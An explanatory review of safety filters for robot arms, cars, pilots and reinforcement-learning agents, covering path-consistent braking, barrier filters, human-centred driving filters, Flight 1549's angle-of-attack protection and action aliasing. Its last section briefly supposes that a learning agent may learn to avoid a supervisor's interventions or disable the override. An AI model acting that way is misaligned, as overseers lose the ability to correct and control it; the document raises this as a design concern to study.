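Römer and colleagues designed a filter that changes when the arm reaches each point on its path but not where the path goes. They call this path-consistent braking. It works as follows:

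1. The policy returns a chunk of changes in joint angles. Adding these to the current angles gives a series of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest smooth trajectory through the waypoints that respects the limits on the joints' speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter takes the next short stretch of this trajectory and attaches a stopping motion along the same path.
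4. A reachability check computes all the space the arm could occupy during this combined motion, and all the space the person could occupy given limits on human speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement error.
5. If the combined motion passes the check, the arm executes the short stretch. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping motion that passed.

The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop. The strict safety rule requires the arm to be at rest whenever contact is possible. A looser version, for tasks such as taking a block from someone's hand, allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury limit. This kind of braking switches the arm to a fallback policy rather than projecting its chosen action onto the safe set.

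This works only if a slow or stationary arm is not itself out of distribution. Demonstrators rarely stop halfway, so a speed of zero partway through a task would be out of distribution for a policy that received the arm's speed. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policy for their real arm only camera images and joint angles, which look the same whether the arm has stopped at a point or is passing through it. In their simulations, speed was less completely separated from the policy's inputs, because the policy received positions from the last two time steps, which together reveal speed.

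### Results with a moving obstacle and with a person

The simulations used three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Römer and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations of each and added a ball that moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. The table lists success rates in percent over 100 trials.

| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
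|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| New controller, filter off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Barrier filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking, strict rule | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| Braking, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

Replacing the original system with the braking version would lower success from 91% to about 70%. Braking itself accounted for almost none of this drop, because the same controller without a filter was already 21 points below the original. Römer and colleagues attribute that gap mostly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles.

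Success also depended on planning for a whole chunk of actions at once. When the filter planned a separate trajectory for each action, average success was only 41% to 44%. A single action gives the planner one destination, while a chunk describes a path the arm can follow without stopping at every waypoint.

The main comparison on a real arm was a sorting task in which the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, with no contact allowed. The policy succeeded in 43% of trials with the barrier filter and 80% with braking. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter pushed it outside the region covered by the training data, while the braking filter kept it inside. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the plots cover only some of the trials and show the gripper's positions, not the quality of the policy's proposals.

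Without a filter, the policy sorted successfully in 77% of trials. Across the real tasks, which also included handing over blocks and feeding, success averaged 79% without a filter and 80% with braking. The unfiltered arm broke the safety rule in every trial, and the braking arm never did.

### Do barrier filters always do this badly?

Römer and colleagues chose and set up the barrier filter they compared against, and other groups have had better results with the technique. When Hu, Liu and colleagues added a barrier filter to π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, average success in simulated scenes with fixed obstacles rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Preventing collisions helped the task because, without the filter, the arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid or disturbed the object it was meant to pick up.

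Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested a barrier filter on the same model with obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. Success averaged about 69% across four groups of tasks both with and without the filter, but with the filter it rose from 48.5% to 78.5% in one group and fell from 86.5% to 66.5% in another.

A drop to 4% is therefore not typical of barrier filters. The other groups used a larger model and constrained only the gripper, not the whole arm, and their obstacles moved less or not at all. Any of these differences could have made their filters less disruptive.

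Long tasks give the filter more chances to push the arm off course, and the results on these tasks are closer to what Römer and colleagues found. In the tests by Park, Zhang and colleagues, success on long tasks fell by 9.5 to 18 points at every level of difficulty. Hu, Liu and colleagues saw success fall from 54.3% to 46.3%, but when they let the policy control the gripper's position but not its orientation, it rose from 35.8% to 43.8%. Failures could also have causes other than unfamiliar observations. An arm can get stuck beside an obstacle or run out of time, and when the filter of Park, Zhang and colleagues can't confidently identify the object to be picked up, it treats every object, including that one, as an obstacle.

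Part of the gap in the original experiment may also come from the difference in safety rules. If a ball rolls towards a stationary arm, the strict braking rule lets the arm stay where it is. A barrier filter that must maintain a distance has to move the arm away, which is a harder requirement and takes the arm off its path. A fairer test would give both filters the same rule.

### When the path has to change

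Braking ensures that the arm is still when contact occurs, but it can't move the arm out of the way. This protects a person who brushes against the arm but doesn't prevent damage from a heavy object that hits it. Braking also fails when the obstacle doesn't move, because an arm that brakes for a box in its way will wait forever, like the robot behind the disc. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and leave replanning around fixed ones to future work.

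One alternative is to guide the arm back to its original path after it avoids an obstacle. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. When an obstacle blocks the path predicted from the chunk, their filter chooses a route around it on the left or right, with a final waypoint back on the original path. They keep the barrier condition but change what the filter minimises, so that it balances closeness to the proposed action against progress along this route. Success rose only from 62.8% to 65.0%, with ten trials per task, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

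Correcting the chunk while the policy is still generating it seems more promising. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) check the whole predicted path after each noise-removal step and make the smallest change that keeps it clear of obstacles. The next step starts from the corrected chunk, so the model can adjust the remaining actions to fit. On long tasks, this method succeeded 76.75% of the time, compared with 43.75% for a barrier filter that corrected finished actions.

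This is still a projection, but of a plan that the model can revise. The comparison doesn't show how much the revision contributes, because the method also looks ten actions ahead. The simulator also gave it exact obstacle positions, while the figures for the other filter match those that Hu, Liu and colleagues published for a system that had to find obstacles in camera images.

### Fixing the steering of a car

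*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies path consistency to a diffusion model that plans a car's trajectory. A tracking controller converts the planned waypoints into steering and acceleration. The filter keeps the steering and corrects only the acceleration, by finding the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies a barrier condition for each relevant nearby vehicle. This amounts to a projection that treats any change to the steering as infinitely large. The filter repeats the correction at every noise-removal step.

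They tested it on 68 simulated traffic scenes, chosen because the unfiltered planner crashed in all of them. The collision rate fell to 10.3%, compared with 74% to 89% for other safety methods. In one scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. A method that could change both steering and acceleration swerved into the oncoming lane, while the path-consistent version waited and then turned. On a standard set of scenes not selected for crashes, an overall driving score that includes progress and comfort rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

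Ku and Lyu did not test their own filter with the steering left free, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from holding it fixed. Correcting only the finished plan gave a collision rate of 16.9%, so repeated correction accounts for a small part. Repeating the correction also made planning five times slower, at about two plans per second.

The guarantee has a gap similar to the robot arm's. The proof that a safe speed always exists relies on the fact that a stopped car does not approach anything, but it does not account for the motion of other vehicles. Ku and Lyu warn that emergency braking can be hazardous in dense traffic.

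### How freely a filter can change the timing

Changing a robot arm's speed can make a trained policy fail more often. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) slowed down trained policies on four real tasks by splitting each action into smaller ones. The success rate fell from 93.8% at normal speed to 82.5% at a commanded half speed and 55.0% at a commanded fifth. Changing the step size changes the observations the policy receives, and this effect was strongest where the path turned, which in these tasks was mostly during grasping and placing. *VOLT* (2026) reports that speeding up caused more failures where the task needed precise motion. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* reports that pausing between chunks of actions changes the robot's dynamics and takes it away from its training conditions.

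Hu, Shan and colleagues avoided most of the loss by slowing the arm less when the predicted path turned. At the lowest commanded speed, this raised success from 55.0% to 90.0%, but the arm ran at 0.40 times its normal speed instead of 0.25. A filter protecting a person cannot ease its braking in this way, because it must stop the arm even if the person's hand arrives during a grasp. Braking probably did so little harm in the experiments of Römer and colleagues because it was occasional and the policy for the real arm received no speed information.

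When an arm carries a block across a table, the path is most of what was intended, so a safety filter can change the timing with little distortion. Timing matters more during a grasp, and speed is a large part of what a throw is meant to achieve.

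## A driver whose steering is corrected by an AI

In this section, the proposed action is what a driver, operator or pilot commands, and intent means what that person was trying to achieve. Researchers can ask the person whether a safety filter preserved that intent, whereas with a robot arm they have to judge from its success at the task.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a filter for people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator. They call it human-centred because it is meant to prevent crashes without taking away the driver's agency, meaning control over what the car does. They compared it with a filter that intervenes only as a last resort and with no filter.

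### A safety value learned from driving

In the racing filter, a neural network learns from driving experience how safe each action is in each state. Unlike a standard control barrier function filter, the racing filter has no equations for how the car moves.

Let m(x) be the car's margin from failure in state x, for example its distance from the edge of the track or from the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. A negative margin means that the car has left the track or hit something. For an action u, let Q(x, u) be the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes u now and drives as safely as possible from then on. Let V(x) be the highest value of Q(x, u) over all actions. If u takes the car to state x′, then

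Q(x, u) = min{m(x), V(x′)}

In words, the worst margin is either the present one or the worst of those still to come. This relation allows learning without a model of the car. After each step, the training program uses the margin and the next state to shift the network's estimate of Q(x, u) towards the right-hand side. Over many steps, information about crashes spreads back to the moments when the car could still have avoided them.

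The filter then imposes a barrier condition on state and action together. A simple condition of this kind is

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x), with γ between 0 and 1

Since Q(x, u) is never larger than V(x′), any action that meets the condition ensures that V(x′) ≥ γV(x). The margin the car can guarantee therefore shrinks by at most a fixed fraction per step. If V(x) is 2 metres and γ is 0.9, the action must leave at least 1.8 metres. The filter executes the permitted action closest to the driver's command. A permitted action exists as long as V(x) is zero or more, because the safest action has Q(x, u) = V(x).

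Oh and colleagues prove that the exact safety value is a valid barrier function. The network only approximates that value, so the filter can still fail where the approximation is poor.

### Late and hard, or early and gentle

The last-resort filter in the comparison switches to a fallback policy only when a command would leave the car with no way to stay safe. The driver therefore has full control until the last moment and then loses it abruptly.

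In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 90 metres behind a stationary vehicle, and the driver holds the speed constant. The car can brake at up to 9 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 50 metres. A last-resort filter therefore does nothing for the first 40 metres. A gradual filter might spread the braking evenly over all 90.

| | Last-resort filter | Gradual filter |
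|---|---|---|
| Start of braking | After 1.3 seconds | At once |
| Braking (metres per second squared) | 9 | 5 |
| Duration of braking | 3.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Squared correction, summed over time | 270 | 150 |

The last-resort filter overrides the driver for less time, while the gradual filter makes smaller changes. Suppose the driver has seen the vehicle and means to brake after one second. There will then be 60 metres left, which is enough to stop the car by braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. The last-resort filter never intervenes, but the gradual filter overrides a safe command throughout the second before the driver brakes.

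Intervening as rarely as possible is therefore a different aim from changing each action as little as possible. A filter that rarely intervenes has to wait until the driver has no time left to act, and by then only a large correction will work. Starting earlier keeps the corrections small, but some will be unnecessary because the driver would have acted in time.

Projecting the late command instead of replacing it doesn't resolve the conflict. At 50 metres from the stationary vehicle, full braking is the only safe action, so projection also leads to full braking. The setting γ determines how early the filter acts. At zero, the filter allows every safe action and intervenes only at the last moment. At one, it allows only the safest action. With any setting above zero, the filter no longer leaves every safe proposal unchanged, as the perfect filter described by Hsu and colleagues does. For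 example, with a guaranteed margin of 2 metres and γ at 0.9, the filter changes a command that would leave 1.5 metres, even though that command is safe.

### What 83 drivers did and reported

Racing drivers might prefer the last-resort filter, since they often want to be close to the limit. Oh and colleagues tested this in person with 83 people of varying skill, split into three groups. According to the *Safety with Agency* project page, everyone drove the first and third sessions without help. In the second session, one group had the human-centred filter, one had the last-resort filter, and one had no filter. The researchers analysed recordings of the driving and the drivers' own answers about it.

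The failure rate was the number of times per minute that a driver left the track or hit something. With the human-centred filter, this rate was close to zero for every participant in the group. The table compares the filter's overall results with those of each alternative.

| Outcome | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Significantly fewer | Fewer, but not significantly |
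| Agency | No loss | Significantly higher |
| Comfort | No loss | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The corrections were also significantly smoother than those of the last-resort filter. The study is good evidence that drivers prefer gradual correction, but weaker evidence that it is safer. If both filters prevent most crashes, a group of this size is unlikely to reveal a difference between them.

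Agency can mean how closely the car follows the driver's commands, or how far the driver feels in control. Researchers can measure the first from recordings, while only the driver can report the second. A driver may still feel in control after a long series of small corrections, because they may not notice them. No filter can match an unassisted car on the first measure, since an unassisted car always does what the driver commands. The finding that agency did not fall compared with no filter therefore most plausibly describes how drivers felt.

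The human-centred filter also had an on-screen display that showed drivers how much it was changing each of their inputs. This makes drivers more likely to notice when the filter takes control, and the display may itself have improved the ratings. A crash in a simulator also can't injure the driver, so people might weigh control against safety differently in a real car.

### Other operators, and commands with two meanings

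Some systems blend a person's command with one from an automatic assistant, which can distort what the person intended before any filter acts. If the person steers left around a post and the assistant steers right, the average points at the post, even though both commands were safe. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) deal with this by applying the barrier condition after the blend, at the step that converts the desired motion of a robot's hand into joint movements.

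In a virtual-reality study, people controlling a robot remotely reported more safety and trust, and less interference, with the assisted system than without it. But the assisted system included both the assistant and the filter, so the ratings don't show how much the filter contributed.

Results with a walking robot were more mixed. The system in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) normally gave the automatic controller a weight of 0.3 and lowered this to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators had to do less with the system. The robot's closest approach to an obstacle's centre was 0.25 metres with the system and 0.16 metres without it, but the user study found no statistically significant gain in safety.

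*Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filter in a real car. The filter changed a human driver's steering only when the car would otherwise cross a lane boundary, and it kept the car in its lane. However, a driver who drifts over the line may turn the wheel in the same way as one who crosses it to avoid a cyclist. A filter that receives only the steering command and the car's position in the lane cannot distinguish these cases, so the correction that helps a drifting driver would also stop a driver from steering around a cyclist.

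### The nose-up command on Flight 1549

Airliners have limited their pilots' commands for decades, and in one well-documented accident such a limit worked against the pilot. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

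The software that limited the captain's commands was conventional control software, not AI. On an A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to flight computers, which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The computers limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Increasing this angle adds lift until the wing stalls and loses much of that lift. When the angle passes a threshold, the computers enter a protection mode in which the stick's position sets the angle, up to a maximum below the angle at which the wing would stall.

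Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the aircraft was in protection mode from a height of 150 feet. The captain began pulling the stick back at about 100 feet. He pulled harder in the last 50 feet and held the stick fully back for the final two seconds.

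A simulation by Airbus showed that the computers had weakened the captain's nose-up commands. The captain was asking for the maximum permitted angle of attack, which was 17.5 degrees for the aircraft's weight and flap setting, but the aircraft hit the water at between 13 and 14 degrees.

The computers reduced the captain's command by more than the angle limit required. The extra reduction came from a feature that damps a slow oscillation in which an aircraft alternately climbs while slowing and descends while speeding up. The feature reduces the commanded angle when the nose rises and the speed falls. Both also happen in a flare, so it opposed the captain's command.

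The aircraft came down at 12.5 feet per second, far above the 3.5 assumed in its certification for water landings, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. It is uncertain how much the missing angle contributed. In simulator tests after the accident, pilots made 12 usable attempts at the same kind of landing, and only one achieved the intended shallow descent. The other 11 touched down on paths between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees below horizontal, compared with 3.4 in the accident. Even pilots who knew what was coming mostly missed the target, so the landing was very hard to do well in any case.

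The NTSB named the bird strike as the probable cause. It listed the captain's difficulty in holding the intended airspeed, a lack of training and guidance, and a certification process that never checked whether pilots could meet the landing targets without engines as contributors to the fuselage damage. It did not list the flight computers as a contributor, but elsewhere in the report it noted that entering protection mode can make the flare harder even when some angle of attack is still available.

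### The case for the limit

The same evidence also strongly supports having the protection. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was flying 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above the stall, though the captain believed it was safely above that speed. The low-speed warning probably stayed silent because ground-proximity alerts had priority, and the captain was too busy to keep watching the speed display. Without the protection, pulling the stick fully back could have stalled the aircraft just above the water.

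The NTSB noted that the protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. It also credited him with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, early in the emergency, which kept the protections working. The case supports a limit on the angle of attack, but it also shows the drawback of reducing a command before it reaches that limit. A pilot about to hit the water may need all of the available margin, even if a racing driver might hardly notice a filter holding some of it back.

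According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a later account by the US aviation regulator, the pilots also did not know that the computers could weaken their commands in this way. Airbus did not cover the effect in its training. The NTSB's remedy was to add it to ground-school courses so that pilots would understand how the aircraft responds in protection mode. An on-screen signal like the one in the racing simulator might have helped this captain less, because he was already overlooking information on the speed display.

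## A learner that cannot tell its unsafe proposals apart

A reinforcement learning agent, which improves its policy by trial and error, often doesn't know when its actions are corrected, just as the pilots of Flight 1549 didn't. It proposes an action, the filter changes it, and the agent receives a reward for the executed action. If the filter turns many different proposals into the same action, the agent receives the same reward for all of them, whether they were slightly or wildly unsafe.

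Intent here means the designers' intent, which they express through the reward.

Suppose an action has two parts, and a rule caps the first part at 1. The filter projects the proposals (2, 0.3) and (5, 0.3) to the same executed action, (1, 0.3), so both earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). When the permitted actions form a convex set, aliasing affects all unsafe proposals on the same line leaving the edge of the set at a right angle.

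### A zero in the capped direction

Most learning algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy in small steps. They estimate how the return, the total reward over time, would change if the proposal changed slightly, and they adjust the policy accordingly. With a filter in place, this depends on how the executed action responds to the proposal. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes that response. For any proposal whose first part is above the cap, it is:

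| | Change in proposed first part | Change in proposed second part |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on executed first part | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on executed second part | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the reward for executing (a, b) is −(a − 0.5)² − (b − 0.8)². The best action is (0.5, 0.8), which the rule permits, so the cap doesn't lower the highest achievable reward. An agent that starts by proposing (2, 0.3) executes (1, 0.3). There, the reward would rise if the executed first part fell or the second part rose, and both slopes have size 1. Multiplying by the Jacobian preserves the slope for the second part but sets the slope for the first to zero. The agent therefore raises the second part to 0.8 and leaves the first at 2. From then on it executes (1, 0.8) and gets a reward of −0.25 instead of 0, and the projection causes the whole loss.

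If the best action were (3, 0.8), the agent would lose nothing to aliasing, because (1, 0.8) would then be the best permitted action. The problem is worse at corners of the safe set. If the rule caps both parts at 1, the proposal (2, 2) becomes (1, 1) and every entry in the Jacobian is zero, so the agent stays at (1, 1) even if (1, 0.2) would earn more.

Real agents are less stuck than this. They usually add random noise to their proposals, so an agent that proposes 1.1 will sometimes try 0.9 and see what reward it gets, though an agent that proposes 5 rarely will. The same neural network also produces proposals for every state, so an update in one state can shift the proposal in another.

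### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

Many agents have a second network, the critic, that estimates the expected return after an action. Engineers can combine such an agent with a filter in two ways, and aliasing occurs at a different point in each.

Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then estimates the value of proposed actions, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. A perfect critic would give (2, 0.3) and (5, 0.3) the same value because the filter caps both to the same action. Its estimates would therefore be flat in the capped direction, and the policy would have no gradient to follow there.

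Alternatively, designers can make the projection the last layer of the policy and pass gradients back through it, as *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The critic then estimates the value of executed actions only, and its estimates vary across those actions. But backpropagation multiplies the critic's gradient by the projection's Jacobian, which removes the component that would move an unsafe proposal back toward the safe set. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem.

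Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy, because the zero in the Jacobian is then exact and affects every update. With the filter outside the policy, errors in the learned critic, which is never perfect, can leave a slope that leads the agent back towards permitted actions. This argument applies to deterministic policies, which return one action in each state. Stochastic policies draw their proposals at random. For common stochastic algorithms whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions, the paper proves that the two arrangements produce identical updates at every step.

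The paper also proves that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. In each, the policy proposes an action, the projection turns the proposal into the executed action, and the system responds. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the system. Any policy in one arrangement therefore has a counterpart in the other with the same return. The argument also works in reverse, because every permitted action is its own projection. The proof assumes that the permitted set is convex and never empty, so that there is always exactly one nearest action. It does not show that a learner will find the best policy in either arrangement.

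### Making the agent pay for corrections

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a chosen weight times the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 1 for proposing (2, 0.3) and 16 for proposing (5, 0.3). The two proposals now earn different rewards, and the agent earns more by moving towards the cap.

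Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried several penalties on a small quadrotor drone and got the best results with this one. They argue that an optimal policy trained this way would never need correcting. Instead of proposing (5, 0.3), the agent can propose (1, 0.3), which has the same result and incurs no penalty. So in principle, the penalty doesn't change which executed actions are best.

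In practice, penalizing unsafe proposals can change what the agent pursues. An agent that explores with random noise cannot keep its proposals exactly at the cap, so it is penalized for overshooting and may learn to stay well below the cap, even where the best action is right at it. For the same reason, it may avoid a narrow gap on the shortest route to its goal.

A penalty in the reward doesn't fix the Jacobian, so it cannot solve the problem when the filter is in the policy. Engineers instead add the squared correction directly to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The gradient of this term reaches the proposal without passing through the projection. However, the term doesn't count corrections that an action will cause later, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the edge of the permitted set. In the example above, the agent would end up proposing (1, 0.8) and still miss (0.5,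 0.8). Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a separate network that estimates all the future corrections a proposal will lead to. In their illustrations, this moved proposals into the interior of the permitted set.

### Moving every proposal towards the centre

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) tested another remedy in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replacing the projection with a ray mask. This pulls every proposal towards the centre of the permitted set. Suppose an action is a single number from −5 to 5, and only values from −1 to 1 are permitted. The basic ray mask divides every proposal by 5. A proposal of 2 becomes 0.4 and a proposal of 5 becomes 1, so they earn different rewards, and the learner receives a fifth of the full signal, where projection would give it none.

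As a side effect, a harmless proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.1. The agent can learn to propose 2.5 when it needs 0.5, but its proposals then make sense only with this mapping. A curved version of the mask changes 0.5 only to 0.46, but it also squeezes unsafe proposals close to the edge of the safe set, where the signal is weak again. At a proposal of 2, the signal is about 7% of full strength.

Walter and colleagues trained agents in simulators that supply exact gradients. On a quadrotor-balancing task, the average return was −157 without a filter, −333 with projection and −251 with the basic ray mask. Adding the squared correction to the loss raised projection's return to roughly that of unfiltered training. On a household-energy task, two learning algorithms did far better with the ray mask than with projection, but a third did far worse, so neither is best in general.

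The paper also tested a shortcut that ignores the mask's Jacobian and passes the full signal back. This can work when the best action is safe. If that action is unsafe, the agent moves toward the point where a line from the centre of the safe set to the action crosses the set's edge, which is usually not the best safe action.

### How much aliasing cost on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a household's battery and heat pump. They trained deterministic policies with the TD3 algorithm and stochastic ones with A2C. Each result covers seven training runs, tested from ten random seeds. The table lists the average returns for TD3, where numbers closer to zero are better. Its results for the remedies use the best of four weights.

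| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with loss term | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave worse results on every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicts, and several training runs never converged. With the better of the two remedies, it gave better results on three tasks and slightly worse results on the quadrotor. However, picking the best weight after testing overstates how well the remedies work, and returns varied widely from run to run. Passing gradients through the projection also made training roughly 4 to 12 times slower.

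The loss term did best on the obstacle task, where the best permitted action usually lies on the edge of the permitted set. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks, where the best action is more often inside it.

The largest drop in performance came from A2C on the pendulum, where an action has only one component, so aliasing can remove the whole signal. The average return was −177.1 without a remedy and −7.1 with the loss term at its best weight.

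The same experiments show that a penalty can draw the agent away from the designers' goal. On the pendulum, with the filter in the environment, TD3's return fell from −11.5 without a penalty to −45.5 at the highest weight. The filter made no corrections in those tests, so no penalty was applied and the entire drop came from worse performance on the task. On the household task, a weight of 1 also eliminated corrections, and the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

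Penalties don't always reduce corrections. When A2C had to steer around obstacles, the highest penalty weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the average number of corrections per test from 57 to 100. This may be partly because the penalty depends on the size of corrections, not their number.

### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

There is a good case that none of this is a fundamental problem. Gros and colleagues show that the zero in the Jacobian is correct. Changing a proposal from 5 to 4.9 does not change what happens, so the true slope of performance is zero in that direction. If a learner leaves the projection out of this calculation, its estimate of the slope is biased. For flat constraints, the right correction is to remove the part of the slope perpendicular to the active constraints.

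When a policy is stochastic, projection can map many proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe set, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues show that the learner can still get an unbiased estimate if it combines the probability of the original proposal with the value of the executed action.

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. This holds no matter how bad the safe actions that the filter substitutes for unsafe ones are, because the agent can learn to propose the best safe action itself.

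Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. The car drove to a goal between pillars in one task and circled as fast as possible inside a walled square in the other. Their filters replaced a rejected proposal with a fallback policy's action rather than the nearest safe action. This makes aliasing more severe, because the agent cannot tell apart any of the proposals rejected in a given state. The filtered agents still matched or beat the unfiltered one. One filter simulated whether the fallback could still bring the car to a safe stop. With this filter, the agent had no safety violations in any of the five training runs per task, and it also learned faster on the circling task. It probably benefited from not spending training time on crashes.

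The theorem's conditions rule out many practical systems, though:

- The filter must be perfect. Barrier filters that alter some safe actions don't qualify, and the best policy under them may earn less.
- The filter, the reward and the behaviour of the environment must stay fixed. This excludes filters that keep learning during training, and surroundings in which other agents adapt.
- Every training run must start inside the safe set.
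- The learning algorithm must actually converge to the best policy, which requires it to try enough different actions.

Aliasing matters for the last condition. In the two-part example, the filter is perfect and the best policy proposes (0.5, 0.8), as the theorem guarantees, but the agent that started at (2, 0.3) never finds that policy. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning under a filter to future work.

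The severity of this problem depends heavily on the algorithm. Their car learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages the policy to keep its proposals varied. When Walter and colleagues used SAC to balance a pendulum, the average return fell from −14 without a filter to −1,083 with projection. They attribute the drop to SAC's use of the probability of the proposed action, which is no longer the action the system executes. PPO, another common algorithm, improved from −596 to −10 on the same task because the filter kept the pendulum near upright.

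### If the filter is later removed or changed

The theorem also requires the agent to run with the same filter it trained with. Two agents that have learned to propose (2, 0.8) and (5, 0.8) under the cap both execute (1, 0.8) and earn −0.25, so no test with the filter on can distinguish their rewards. Without the filter, the first earns −2.25 and the second −20.25. Loosening the cap can also lower their rewards. If the designers raise it from 1 to 3, every action that was permitted before still is, but the agents now execute (2, 0.8) and (3, 0.8) and earn −2.25 and −6.25.

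*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested three agents moving among four obstacles after the filter was removed. Agents trained with SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes, which the paper attributes to action aliasing. Agents trained with a method that stays closer to the actions in its training data collided in 8.0%. With 16 agents, both methods led to a collision in every episode because the training data contained no crowded near-misses.

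The paper addresses this by training the policy to imitate a controller whose actions the filter has already corrected. With this added, no agents collided in the original setting, and between 2% and 13% of episodes with 16 agents ended in a collision. Weighting the task reward more heavily in training raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, but also led to more collisions in the larger group.

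Dependence on the filter is less of a concern for designers who intend to keep it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy can then learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. Zhang and colleagues also trained their humanoid with its filter in place, and they left safety out of the reward so that it would not compete with the task. Leaving out the safety term avoids the side effects of penalties but gives the agent no direct incentive to propose safe actions.

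A penalty helps with that, but it may not help enough to make the filter unnecessary. In the quadrotor task of Markgraf and colleagues, the TD3 agent with the filter in its environment needed an average of 194 corrections per test. The highest penalty weight cut this to 46 and improved the return, but switching the filter off afterwards would still let those 46 unsafe proposals through.

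## Agents that learn while a supervisor overrides them

A learning agent can fail to learn from a correction, as in the action aliasing examples, but it can also learn to avoid being corrected. If a supervisor's override lowers its reward, the agent may learn to avoid situations where the supervisor can intervene, or to disable the override. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm, and partly on whether the agent credits each reward to the action it proposed or to the one it executed.

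Intent here means that of the designers, who want the agent to accept its supervisor's overrides but also to avoid damage that would make it act wrongly.

### Shields and minimum interference

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a formal specification, usually for an agent that picks from a short list of actions. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

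In one of their examples, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because that could add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, and the level has to stay below 100.

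To find such limits, the method builds a game from the specification and a rough model of the environment. The environment chooses what happens next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. A standard algorithm finds every position from which the agent can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such position. The water tank game has 602 positions.

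Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that takes the first approach, giving the agent a yes-or-no mask over its actions at every training step.

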